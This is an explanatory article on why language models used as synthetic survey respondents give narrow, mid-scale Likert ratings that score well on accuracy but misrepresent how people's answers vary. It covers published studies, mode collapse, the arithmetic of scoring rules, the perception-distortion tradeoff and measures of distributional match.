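# Why language models' narrow ratings can look accurate while misrepresenting how people differ

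## What does it mean for a model's ratings to be accurate but unrealistic?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in surveys. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it to answer as that person would, and treats the reply as data. This is far cheaper than recruiting people, and market researchers, political scientists and psychologists have tried it. Many of their questions use a rating scale, a set of ordered answers such as 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The most common kind is the Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert.

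On rating scales, language models' answers often cluster around one value, while people's answers spread out. The models' answers can still score well on the tests researchers use to check them.

### A shopping survey where almost every answer is 3

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. Each survey had shown one idea to between 150 and 400 Americans and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy it. Across all the surveys, there were 9,300 participants. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the same question. For each human participant, they told the model to act as a shopper with that person's age, income and other known traits, showed it the product slide, and had it reply with a single digit.

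Most people had answered 4 or 5. The models nearly always answered 3.

| | Average rating | Share of attainable correlation | Similarity to people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 82% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.17 | 80% | 0.39 |

The correlation column measures whether the products that people liked more also got higher average ratings from the model. People's average ratings for the 57 products differed by only a few tenths of a point, so even a second panel of real shoppers would not have reproduced the order exactly. To estimate how well a second panel would do, Maier and colleagues randomly split each survey's participants in half 2,000 times and correlated the two halves' average ratings. GPT-4o's raw correlation with people was 0.66, about four fifths of the correlation between the halves.

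The similarity column compares the whole pattern of answers. Each score is 1 minus the largest gap between the share of people and the share of synthetic shoppers who answer at or below the same point on the scale. For example, if a quarter of people answer 3 or lower and every synthetic shopper answers exactly 3, the gap at 3 is 75 percentage points and the similarity is 0.25, almost exactly GPT-4o's score.

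A model that answers 3 almost every time can rank products only through its occasional 2s and 4s. If it gives only 2s, 3s and 4s, a product's average is 3 plus the share of 4s minus the share of 2s. A product with 10% 4s and 2% 2s averages 3.08, while one with 2% 4s and 8% 2s averages 2.94. That difference is small, but it shows up clearly across 300 synthetic shoppers because such uniform answers carry little sampling noise. Correlation doesn't show whether the averages are too low or too close together, because subtracting a point from every average or halving all the differences between them leaves it unchanged.

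These ratings might be enough for a company that only wants to know which ideas to develop first, but they are useless for estimating how many people would definitely buy, because almost no synthetic shopper answered 5.

Changing the set-up helped only a little. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, left the results about the same. Given a written description instead of the slide, GPT-4o reached 90% of the attainable correlation and a similarity of 0.36, but its average was still 2.96. When the team nudged the models towards the top of the scale, similarity rose slightly but the ranking got worse. Maier and colleagues attribute the problem to asking for a bare number rather than to the models themselves, and they got far more realistic results by having the models answer in words first.

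*Beyond Averages* (2026) reports a similar result with other purchase data. Several models predicted which combinations of brand and promotion people found more attractive, with correlations above 0.85, but missed most of the variation in how people responded to each combination.

### Vocabulary

A synthetic respondent is a language model that researchers prompt to answer a survey as a person would. The persona is the description of that person in the prompt, which can be a few demographic facts or hundreds of earlier answers. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent whose persona comes from one real individual's data and whose answers researchers compare with that same individual's. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset built for digital twins, with answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each.

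A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it produces a plausible continuation. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that people or other models have written or selected. In preference training, people or another model judge which of several answers is best, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Developers often combine the last two, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known combination. "Alignment tuning" covers the parts of post-training that rely on demonstrations and preferences, so it excludes, for example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems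 with checkable answers.

Suppose ten people rate a product 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The distribution is the share of people who chose each rating. Here, 10% chose 2, 10% chose 3, 50% chose 4 and 30% chose 5. The mean is the average rating, which is 4. The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, or about 0.9 in this example. If all ten people had answered 4, the standard deviation would be zero.

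Studies use "accuracy" to mean different things. For rating scales, it usually means how close each of the model's answers is to the matching human answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses the common formula, which takes the average absolute gap between each digital twin's answer and the matching human's, divides it by the range of the scale, and subtracts the result from 1. On two questions about redistributing income, the twins scored around 0.78. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the range is 4, that score means an average error of nearly a full point.

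### Average, spread and person

In the earlier example of ten people with a mean rating of 4, a model that answers 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right but the spread completely wrong. If it instead gives the ten real answers but assigns them to the wrong people, it gets both the average and the spread right, but its ratings don't show who likes the product.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) use this kind of shuffling in *Item-Mean Surrogates* to separate three properties. A model has item-mean fidelity if its average answer to a question matches people's average. It has distributional fidelity if its answers have the same spread and shape around that average as people's answers do. It has individual fidelity if it also gets right how each person differs from the average. Shuffling preserves the first two properties but destroys the third.

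Which property matters depends on how the ratings will be used. Ranking product ideas requires the averages to be in the right order. Estimating how many voters strongly oppose a policy requires the right distribution of answers. Filling in an answer that a particular participant skipped requires the right answer for that participant.

The model that best predicts individuals' answers may not best match how spread out those answers are. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) gave four models the profiles of real participants in a European survey about attitudes to artificial intelligence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual participants' answers, but other models sometimes matched the spread better. Conventional statistical models, which had learned from other participants' real answers, beat all four at predicting individuals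 and came close to the true averages, but their predictions were much less spread out than the real answers. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also warn against assuming that more spread is better, since the extra variation may be noise or bias. They add another test that matters to social scientists, which is whether the generated answers preserve relationships such as differences between age groups or countries.

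Researchers mostly check averages. Ahn and colleagues found that of 52 papers that used synthetic respondents, 35 tested only item means, 11 tested distributions, and six compared the model with each participant across several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement measure over the answers, and a model that gives everybody the same answer can still score well that way. Checks of variation were more common in a smaller review. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared the model with human data. All 14 checked averages, and nine checked variation, usually finding less of it than among people.

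### From silicon samples to mode collapse

Argyle, Busby and colleagues popularized the idea in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of American voters, they wrote a short first-person backstory giving race, age, party, church attendance and similar facts. They then had the original GPT-3, a base model, complete a sentence about how this person had voted. They called the resulting set of artificial voters a "silicon sample".

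GPT-3's vote totals were close to the real ones. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, against 40.4% among the real participants. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, against 41.2%. Its individual votes matched the real ones 85% to 89% of the time, although for independents in 2020 agreement fell to 53%, barely better than chance. In another experiment, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and asked it for the twelfth. The relationships between answers were similar to those in people's real answers, but the researchers did not check whether each person's twelfth answer was right.

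A two-way vote is an easy test of whether a model captures spread, because the share choosing one option determines the whole distribution. If 40% of synthetic voters choose Romney, then 60% don't. On a five-point or hundred-point scale, very different distributions can have the same average.

In a study published in 2024, political scientists had ChatGPT take on personas from the same election survey and rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Wu and colleagues, the averages were roughly right, but the answers varied much less than people's. Analyses of how opinions depend on a person's characteristics often led to different conclusions when they used ChatGPT's answers instead of people's, and sometimes to opposite ones. The same prompt could also give a different distribution a few months later. Wu and colleagues describe the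 contrast between the two projects as a paradox. Part of the explanation may be that the later project used finer scales than the earlier one, and a chatbot with post-training instead of a base model.

By then, people were calling this narrowing "mode collapse," a term from image generation with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. A mode is a peak in a distribution, a kind of output that comes up often. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as a generator learning to turn several different inputs into the same output. According to the tutorial, total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when a generator keeps producing different views of the same dog.

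The phrase "mode collapse" came into use for language models in 2022, through an essay comparing OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version with post-training. The newer model put far more probability on its top choices for the next word and kept giving the same few answers. The essay suggested that RLHF was the cause, an explanation that has persisted despite later corrections. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported OpenAI's account that text-davinci-002 had been trained with a form of supervised fine-tuning, and that text-davinci-003 was the model trained with RLHF. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in the model with supervised fine-tuning. The term is now used more loosely, as in *Generative AI mode collapse*, which applies it to the loss of variety after post-training in general, whichever method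 is responsible.

The older meaning fits surveys better. The 2022 essay was mainly about one prompt producing nearly the same text again and again, whereas in the shopping study, hundreds of different personas produced the same rating of 3.

### The explanation under test

Put together, these strands make a tidy explanation of why synthetic respondents can look accurate and unrealistic at once. It rests on three separate claims:

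1. Narrow answers raise accuracy scores. When a model can't tell who will differ from the average, staying near the average keeps its errors small, whereas guessing at differences adds new ones. This is a matter of arithmetic.

2. Models do answer narrowly. This is a matter of measurement, and it has to hold for recent models as well as for GPT-4o. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran 37 models through a set of workplace questionnaires and found that synthetic respondents still use less of the scale than people do.

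3. Alignment tuning is why. This is a claim about cause, and the most disputed of the three. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) supports it, and coins the term "consensus collapse" for a narrowing that alignment tuning brings about. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) gives a reason for doubt: conventional statistical models, which never went through alignment tuning, narrowed their answers too. That would make the narrowing partly a result of the task itself, since anyone who has to guess a stranger's answer from a few facts will tend to guess close to the average.

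## Why can giving everyone the same middling answer score well?

Suppose 100 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten choose 1, twenty choose 2, forty choose 3, twenty choose 4 and ten choose 5. Two models predict each person's answer with no information about the individuals. The first predicts 3 for everybody. The second draws each prediction at random from the true distribution of answers, so it predicts about ten 1s, twenty 2s and so on.

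The first model is exactly right about 40 people, off by one point for another 40, and off by two points for the remaining 20. Its average gap is 0.8 points. The scale has a range of 4, so the model's accuracy is 1 − 0.8/4, or 0.80.

The second model's answers look just like people's, but its average gap is 1.2 points and its accuracy is only 0.70. It does no better than the first model for people at the ends of the scale, and worse for people who chose an answer between the ends. For someone who chose 1, both models miss by 2 points on average, because the second model's occasional 1s offset its 4s and 5s.

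### The best single answer depends on the score

In this example, 3 is the mean, the median (the middle answer when the answers are sorted) and the mode (the most common answer). Each of these is the best guess under a different scoring method, but the example hides that difference because all three are the same number.

- **Average gap: the median.** Moving a guess from 3 to 4 brings it one point closer to everyone who chose 4 or 5, and takes it one point further from everyone who chose 3 or less. The move pays only if more than half of people are above 3.
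- **Squared error: the mean.** Squaring makes one miss of two points as costly as four misses of one point, so extreme answers pull the best guess towards them.
- **Exact matches: the mode.** Near misses count for nothing, so the best guess is whatever most people chose.

Depending on how errors are scored, a forecaster who knows less can score better. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared several forecasters. One knew how volatile the price was each day and predicted the correct mean for that day. Another always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant prediction had a smaller average gap between forecast and price, 0.96 against 0.97. The correct mean did worse on this score because the price was usually low with occasional spikes, so its median was well below its mean. On squared error, the informed forecaster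 did better, with 5.07 against 7.61. A further forecaster, who had the same information but reported the median, cut the average gap to 0.86.

Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a particular quantity such as the mean. The usual survey prompt does neither. "Answer as this person would" could mean giving the best single guess about the person, or giving one plausible answer from someone like them. The accuracy formula suits only the first reading. A model given only the shares in the first example should answer 3 every time under that reading, but vary its answers under the second.

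Answering 3 isn't always a good strategy, though. The table gives the accuracy of three strategies for three sets of human answers, with the share of exact matches in brackets.

| Share of people choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Always 3 | Always 4 | Random draws from the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10% | 0.80 (40%) | 0.70 (20%) | 0.70 (26%) |
| 5, 5, 15, 35, 40% | 0.675 (15%) | 0.80 (35%) | 0.72 (31%) |
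| 40, 10, 0, 10, 40% | 0.55 (0%) | 0.55 (10%) | 0.51 (34%) |

In the second row, most people are positive, and always answering 3 scores worse than random draws on both measures. Always answering 4 gives the highest accuracy because 4 is the median. Always answering 5, the most common answer, gives the most exact matches (40%) but lowers accuracy to 0.75. A mid-scale answer scores well only when people's typical answer is near the middle. In the shopping surveys, most people answered 4 or 5, so the models' 3s were a poor guess at individual shoppers' answers.

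The third row shows a divided population. Nobody chose 3, so always answering 3 never matches anyone, yet it still scores slightly higher on accuracy than random draws. Any answer from 2 to 4 does equally well here, because half of people are at 2 or below and half are at 4 or above. An accuracy of 0.55 at least looks poor. The danger is greater when most people cluster near the middle and a minority hold strong views, because a model can then miss the whole minority and still score 0.80.

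Random draws can never produce more exact matches than always giving the most common answer. Their match rate is an average of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves, so it can't be higher than the largest share. In the third row, always answering 1 would match 40% of people, while random draws would match 34%.

### How much should a model's answers vary?

The models in these examples had no information about individuals. A synthetic respondent is given a persona, so some of its variation should be in the right direction. How much variation helps depends on how often it is right, and can be calculated exactly for squared error.

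Take one item. The gap between the model's answer and a person's answer has two parts. One is the difference between the model's mean and the human mean, which is the same for everybody. The other is the difference between how far the model's answer is from its own mean and how far the person's answer is from the human mean. Squaring the sum of the two parts produces a cross-term, but deviations from a mean average out to zero, so the cross-term disappears once we average over people. Expanding what remains gives:

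average squared error = (difference of means)² + (model SD)² + (human SD)² − 2 × correlation × model SD × human SD

Here SD is the standard deviation, its square is the variance, and the correlation is the person-level one, across people within the item. The model's SD appears in two terms: its square always adds error, while the last term subtracts error in proportion to the correlation. If the correlation is zero, all variation in the model's answers adds error.

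Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, write the same quantity as (difference of means)² + (difference of SDs)² + 2 × model SD × human SD × (1 − correlation). Matching the human SD removes the middle term, but the last term grows with the model's SD unless the correlation is perfect, so matching is best only in that case.

To find the spread that minimizes the error, suppose the means are equal and measure everything in human SDs. Let *k* be the spread ratio and *r* the person-level correlation. The squared error is then 1 + *k*² − 2*rk*, or (1 − *r*²) + (*k* − *r*)². Only the second term depends on the spread, so for any positive correlation, the error is lowest when the spread ratio equals the correlation.

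The next table gives the squared error at several spread ratios. A model that gives everyone the human mean scores 1.00.

| Correlation | Spread ratio 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The top right cell shows a model that draws its answers at random from the true distribution. Its answers vary as much as people's do but are unrelated to any individual's answer, so its squared error is exactly twice that of always giving the mean. In the first worked example, the two errors are 2.4 and 1.2.

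A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.197. At that level, the best-scoring spread is about a fifth of the human spread. On the scale in the first example, where the human SD is 1.1, a model would have that spread if it answered 3 for 95% of people, 2 for 2.5% and 4 for 2.5%. Such a model could be making good use of the information it had, provided the actual answers of the few people it rated 4 averaged about 4.

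The right-hand column shows that a model whose answers vary as much as people's needs a correlation above 0.5 to score better than the constant answer. Ahn and colleagues found that even when the same people answered about four weeks apart, their answers correlated at only 0.61, after subtracting each question's average.

These results apply to squared error, but survey studies mostly use the average gap. For bell-shaped answers, the best spread is the same under both measures, and on a five-point scale it should be roughly similar. Real knowledge about individuals also improves the average gap very little. With a correlation of 0.2 and the ideal spread, the average gap is only 2% smaller than with the constant answer. If the human SD is 1.1, accuracy rises from about 0.781 to 0.785.

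In a study by Peng and colleagues, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. Their answers correlated at 0.105 with those of twins built from demographic facts alone and at 0.555 with those of twins built from the full records, yet accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. If the twins both answer 3, each is one point off. If they answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, although their answers now reflect the difference between the two people. In terms of the formula, the correlation and the spread are now perfect, but the model's mean is a point too high, which adds exactly as much error as the better ordering removes.

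The same arithmetic applies to forecasting, which doesn't involve imitating people. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove the result about the best spread in general form: when a forecast is scaled to minimise squared error, its spread relative to the target's equals the absolute value of their correlation. They had noticed that forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks were almost flat, while forecasts of trading volume for the same stocks, with the same set-up, mostly were not. The result would lead us to expect this difference, because volume is much easier to predict than returns.

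When the researchers trained models to maximise correlation directly, the models ranked the stocks better, but their forecasts varied over 20 times as much as real returns. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the training did nothing to limit the spread. Wan and colleagues also stress that their result describes the best scale for a forecast, and a model's actual forecasts can vary much more or less than that. Similarly, the formula explains why narrow survey answers score well, but a model may give them for some other reason. A later section discusses how much spread a persona can justify.

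### The same conflict in image restoration

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved a broader version of this conflict for programs that estimate an original picture from a blurred or noisy one. The outputs can be judged on distortion, which is how far each one is from its original, and on perceptual quality, which is how closely the outputs as a group match the statistics of natural pictures. For surveys, the counterparts are accuracy and distributional realism.

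In one demonstration, Blau and Michaeli added noise to pictures made of 100 small tiles, then restored them in two ways. Most tiles were handwritten digits, and about one in eleven was blank. The first method minimised squared error by averaging all the tiles that could lie behind the noise, which produced grey smudges unlike any real digit. The second aimed for exact matches by choosing the single most probable tile, and it chose more blanks as the noise increased. Blanks are all identical, while handwritten digits all differ a little, so a blank is the most likely exact match when the noise hides nearly everything. A model that answers 3 whenever it can't tell people apart is making the same kind of guess.

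Blau and Michaeli's theorem shows that, however error is measured, the best attainable realism stays the same or gets worse as the permitted error falls. Choosing a different measure can make the conflict between accuracy and realism milder, but it can't remove the conflict in general. The conflict disappears when the input fully determines the answer, so a model could be both accurate and realistic if a persona determined exactly what its owner would say.

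They also show that, under squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. A program can reach that limit by drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the damaged input. The survey equivalent would be to draw an answer at random from those given by people who fit the persona. Drawing from everybody's answers would be just as realistic overall, but it would ignore what the persona reveals.

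Blau and Michaeli note that the true price is often lower than double. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) studied the trade-off further, and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the resulting formula for squared error:

lowest error at a given realism = minimum error + (*P*\* − *P*)²

*P* is the distance between the distribution of outputs and the true one, and *P*\* is that distance for the most accurate outputs. For bell-shaped answers with the right mean, the distance is the difference between the SDs. At a correlation of 0.2, the most accurate answers have a spread ratio of 0.2 and an error of 0.96. Widening the answers to the full human spread adds 0.8², or 0.64, to the error, which gives the 1.60 in the table above. Widening them halfway, to a ratio of 0.6, adds only 0.16.

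So restoring half the missing spread adds a quarter as much error as restoring all of it. That holds only if the extra spread comes from exaggerating the differences the model already predicts. Adding random noise to get from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the error by 0.32, twice as much as exaggerating those differences would.

The trade-off between accuracy and realism doesn't justify every narrow model, because it applies only to methods that are already about as good as they can be. Other methods can improve on both. In the tile experiment, Blau and Michaeli trained a program on a mix of the two goals, and it matched the distortion of the most-probable-tile method with far more realistic pictures. Similarly, in the second row of the first table, even uninformed random draws beat always answering 3 on both accuracy and realism.

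### Other scores pick other winners

Real survey data show how much a predictor's ranking can depend on the measure. In *Beyond Averages*, 52 people in South Korea said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of 12 promotions. The researchers scored language models and two artificial predictors. One always answered with the human average for the given promotion. The other gave the same distribution for every promotion, pooled from all the human answers.

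The first predictor matched the averages perfectly by construction, while the second was off by 0.58 packs. But the second did better on the full distributions. Answers would have to shift by an average of 0.64 packs to turn its predicted distribution into the actual one, compared with 2.67 packs for the first predictor. This test compared averages and distributions for each promotion, but much the same conflict arises when scoring individual people's answers.

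Some agreement scores reward spread instead. Quadratic-weighted kappa compares a model's squared error with the error expected from pairing the same two sets of answers at random. A wider set of answers has a larger error under random pairing, so kappa can rise even when the answers get no closer to people's. When the means are equal, kappa is 2*rk*/(1 + *k*²), where *r* is the correlation and *k* is the ratio of the model's spread to people's. For any positive correlation, this is highest when *k* is 1. At a correlation of 0.2, a model with the human spread has a kappa of 0.20, while one with the spread that minimises squared error has a kappa of only 0.08.

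Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found this in practice. They had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines, based on six facts about each person, and varied the wording and arrangement of the prompt. Kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but in eight of those squared error rose too, so the improvement came from the spread and average of the answers rather than from smaller errors. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest kappa but also the largest average gap between its answers and people's, 0.97 of a point on a five-point scale. Its answers had 1.64 times the variance of people's.

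A high kappa doesn't guarantee a realistic distribution of answers either. On the other question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, more formal prompts raised Claude's kappa but moved its distribution further from the real one.

A researcher who wants to know the distribution could avoid the problem by asking the model for a probability for each point on the scale and grading those probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Gneiting explains that the expected penalty under such a rule is lowest for a forecaster who reports the probabilities they believe, so hedging towards the middle brings no advantage.

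### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is the right measure when someone needs one guess per person and larger errors do more harm. For example, a company estimating how much a particular customer will like a product has no use for randomness that makes its guesses look more realistic. Blau and Michaeli likewise say that in medical imaging, being close to the original may matter more than looking natural. For evaluating methods in general, they recommend reporting measures of both.

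The score also needs a baseline for comparison. Always answering 3 requires no knowledge of individuals, but it scores 0.80 in the first example and 0.55 in the third, because people's answers are more spread out in the third. Peng and colleagues found that answers picked uniformly at random already scored 0.629 on their outcomes. A better comparison is the item-mean baseline, which gives everyone the average human answer to each question. It beat the language models in all four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined.

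If a model beats the best constant answer on new people, its answers must contain some information about how those people differ, but a model can lose to the constant and still have such information. For example, if its answers have half the spread of human answers and a correlation of 0.2 with them, its squared error is 1.05, compared with 1 for the constant. The correlation would reveal the information in its answers, and shrinking them towards their mean would bring the error slightly below the constant's.

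Accuracy is a poor check of whether a model has the average right, as the twins who answered 3 and 5 show, so it is better to compare the averages directly. When Peng and colleagues did this, the twins' average was typically 0.35 human SDs from the true one. They estimated that this was about as precise as asking 10 people. But they squared the average miss instead of averaging the squared misses, which understates the error, so the true number is probably below 10. That precision might be enough to discard a hopeless product idea, but a survey of a few dozen people would give a better estimate.

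## What does the standard deviation show, and what does it miss?

A model can match people's average on a question while giving nearly the same answer for everyone, so researchers check the spread separately. They usually use the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. Researchers also call it the SD ratio, deviation ratio or dispersion ratio.

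The ten people in the earlier product example had a mean rating of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Suppose a model playing the same ten people gives one 3, eight 4s and one 5. Its mean is also 4, but the squared distances from the mean add up to only 2. The average squared distance is therefore 0.2, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.45. The spread ratio is 0.45/0.89, or 0.5.

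Some papers compare variances instead, which makes the same answers look narrower, with a ratio of 0.25 here. The vaccine answers with 1.64 times the human variance had a spread ratio of about 1.28.

If every answer from the model dropped by a point, the spread ratio would still be 0.5. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of synthetic consumers and visual marketing, therefore reports both the ratio and the gap between the model's mean and people's. When the researchers gave the models empirical evidence, the models' averages moved closer to people's in all four set-ups, but the spread ratio stayed below 1 throughout.

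The two measures can favor different models. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) compared several kinds of digital twin with the people they represented. In one set-up with GPT-4.1, the twins' averages were typically only 0.17 human standard deviations from the true averages, but the median spread ratio was 0.49. Twins built with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a median ratio of 0.95, but their averages were typically about twice as far from the true ones.

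Medians also hide differences between questions. In that GPT-4.1 set-up, the twins' answers varied at least as much as people's on almost a third of the questions, even though the median was 0.49.

### Four standard deviations under one name

Suppose a model answers two questions as each of a hundred personas. It gives 2 on the first question and 4 on the second for every persona, every time we ask. The standard deviation is 0 if we compare answers to the same question, and 1 if we pool the answers to both.

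| Answers compared | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Different people, same question | 0 |
| Same person, different questions | 1 |
| Same prompt, repeated runs | 0 |
| All answers pooled | 1 |

The spread ratio defined above uses the first of these. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, for example, computes it across people, separately for each outcome.

The standard deviation across one person's answers describes how much of the scale that person uses. It averaged 0.79 points for synthetic respondents and 1.19 for real employees in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit of 37 models on Lithuanian workplace questionnaires. This measure can't show whether respondents differ from each other. If half a sample answered 2 to every question and the other half answered 4, each person's standard deviation would be zero, although the sample would be sharply divided.

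Pooling a model's answers from different periods can hide how little they vary within each one. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model answered a survey of finance chiefs' optimism for 93 quarters. The standard deviation of all its answers was 16.2, close to the 17.6 for real finance chiefs. Within a typical quarter, though, the standard deviation was 12.3 for the model and 16.5 for the real finance chiefs. On average, the model's quarterly standard deviation was 0.75 times theirs.

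The pooled figure looks better because the model's average optimism varied more from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation of 9.5 compared with 6.7 for people. Pooled variance is roughly the variance within quarters plus the variance between them. The model's ratings varied too little within quarters and its average varied too much between them, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

### Why repeated runs don't stand for different people

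A model's answer to the same prompt can change from run to run, so a researcher might treat 20 runs as 20 respondents. Brousse and Radpour (2026) tested this approach in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. They wrote 60 sentences about people's abilities, half with "even" and half with "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor cook, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. 108 people rated the ability of the person in each sentence, using four layouts of a five-point scale. Llama 3.3 70B rated every sentence 20 times in each layout, at a temperature of 1.0.

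People gave the "even" sentences an average rating of 2.07 and the "only" sentences 4.31. Llama's averages were 1.41 and 5.00. Like people, it rated the "only" sentences higher, but it gave every one of them the top rating in every run, 2,400 times in all. Its ratings had a narrow spread but clustered at the end of the scale rather than in the middle.

Brousse and Radpour then varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the ratings hardly changed. Temperature changes the probabilities a model already assigns to its possible answers. If a model gives a rating of 5 a probability of 99.99% and a rating of 4 the remaining 0.01%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 only lowers the probability of a 5 to about 99%.

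Repeated runs could, in principle, reproduce a population's distribution of answers. If 30% of people would answer 4, for example, the model would need to give 4 a probability of 30%. Llama's probabilities were far from the shares of people who gave each answer. Even if they had matched, the runs would have had no ages, political parties or earlier answers attached, so a researcher couldn't use them to study how one kind of person differs from another.

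When models answer as personas, the variance across synthetic respondents comes from differences between the personas' typical answers and from run-to-run variation within each persona. Raising the temperature mainly increases the run-to-run variation. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) gave models profiles of real Turkish survey respondents and found that the spread ratio stayed near 0.5 at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. In *SYN-DIGITS*, raising the temperature to 0.7 changed the median ratio only from 0.76 to 0.79.

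Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured the two parts by having models answer as the same 30 employees, 20 times for each employee. For the median model, about 87% of the variance in questionnaire scores came from differences between employees and 13% from differences between runs. When real people take such questionnaires twice, about 78% of the variance comes from differences between people. Most of these models were therefore at least as consistent as people. Their answers were narrow because the typical answers for different employees were too close together.

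### Equal spread, different answers

Suppose eight people answer 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Six are neutral and two hold strong, opposite views. A model simulating them gives four 2s and four 4s, as if the population were split into two moderate camps. Both sets have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the spread ratio is 1.

Several other measures can help here:

- **Wasserstein distance** is the average number of scale points by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It picks up differences in average, spread and shape, and counts a large miss as worse than a small one.
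- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares the shares of people choosing each option, and works even when the options have no order. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.
- **Entropy** measures how evenly answers spread over the options. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer, and researchers can compute it without any human data.
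- **Skewness** shows whether the longer tail of answers is on the low side or the high side.

The table compares three possible sets of model answers with the eight people's answers, which have an entropy of 1.06 bits. All the sets are symmetrical, so their skewness is zero, or undefined when every answer is the same.

| Model's answers | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Entropy (bits) |
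|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 2s, four 4s | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Eight 3s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| People's answers, shuffled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |

The model with two camps matches people's standard deviation and almost matches their entropy, but the other two measures show that its distribution differs from theirs. Always answering 3 gives a standard deviation of zero, yet it is closer to people's distribution on both of those measures than the two-camp model is, because most people answered 3.

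Yan and colleagues' formula for squared error, given earlier, can measure differences in shape between two sets of answers with the same mean and spread. If we sort both sets from lowest to highest before pairing them, the formula gives a squared Wasserstein distance, and its last term, which depends on the correlation, measures the difference in shape. For the model with two camps, the sorted answers correlate at only 0.5, and the whole error comes from this term.

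Jensen–Shannon divergence, by contrast, ignores how far apart answers are on the scale. If everyone answers 5, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers 1 both get the worst possible score. But as *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) explains, the measure stays finite when the model never chooses an option that some people choose. The related Kullback–Leibler divergence can become infinite in that case, which is common when a model's answers are narrow.

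How closely a model appears to match people can depend on the measure used. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers with those of human experts in security surveys. It used two measures of the gap between distributions, and the match looked consistently better on Jensen–Shannon divergence than on a score based on chi-square.

Özkan reports the spread ratio separately because a single score can hide narrowness. In one check, a slightly compressed version of people's answers had a spread ratio of 0.89 and scored 88 out of 100 for overall match, which Özkan presents as excellent despite the lost variance. The two numbers look about equally good, but only the ratio shows that the answers were too narrow, since answers that were too wide or off-center could also have scored 88.

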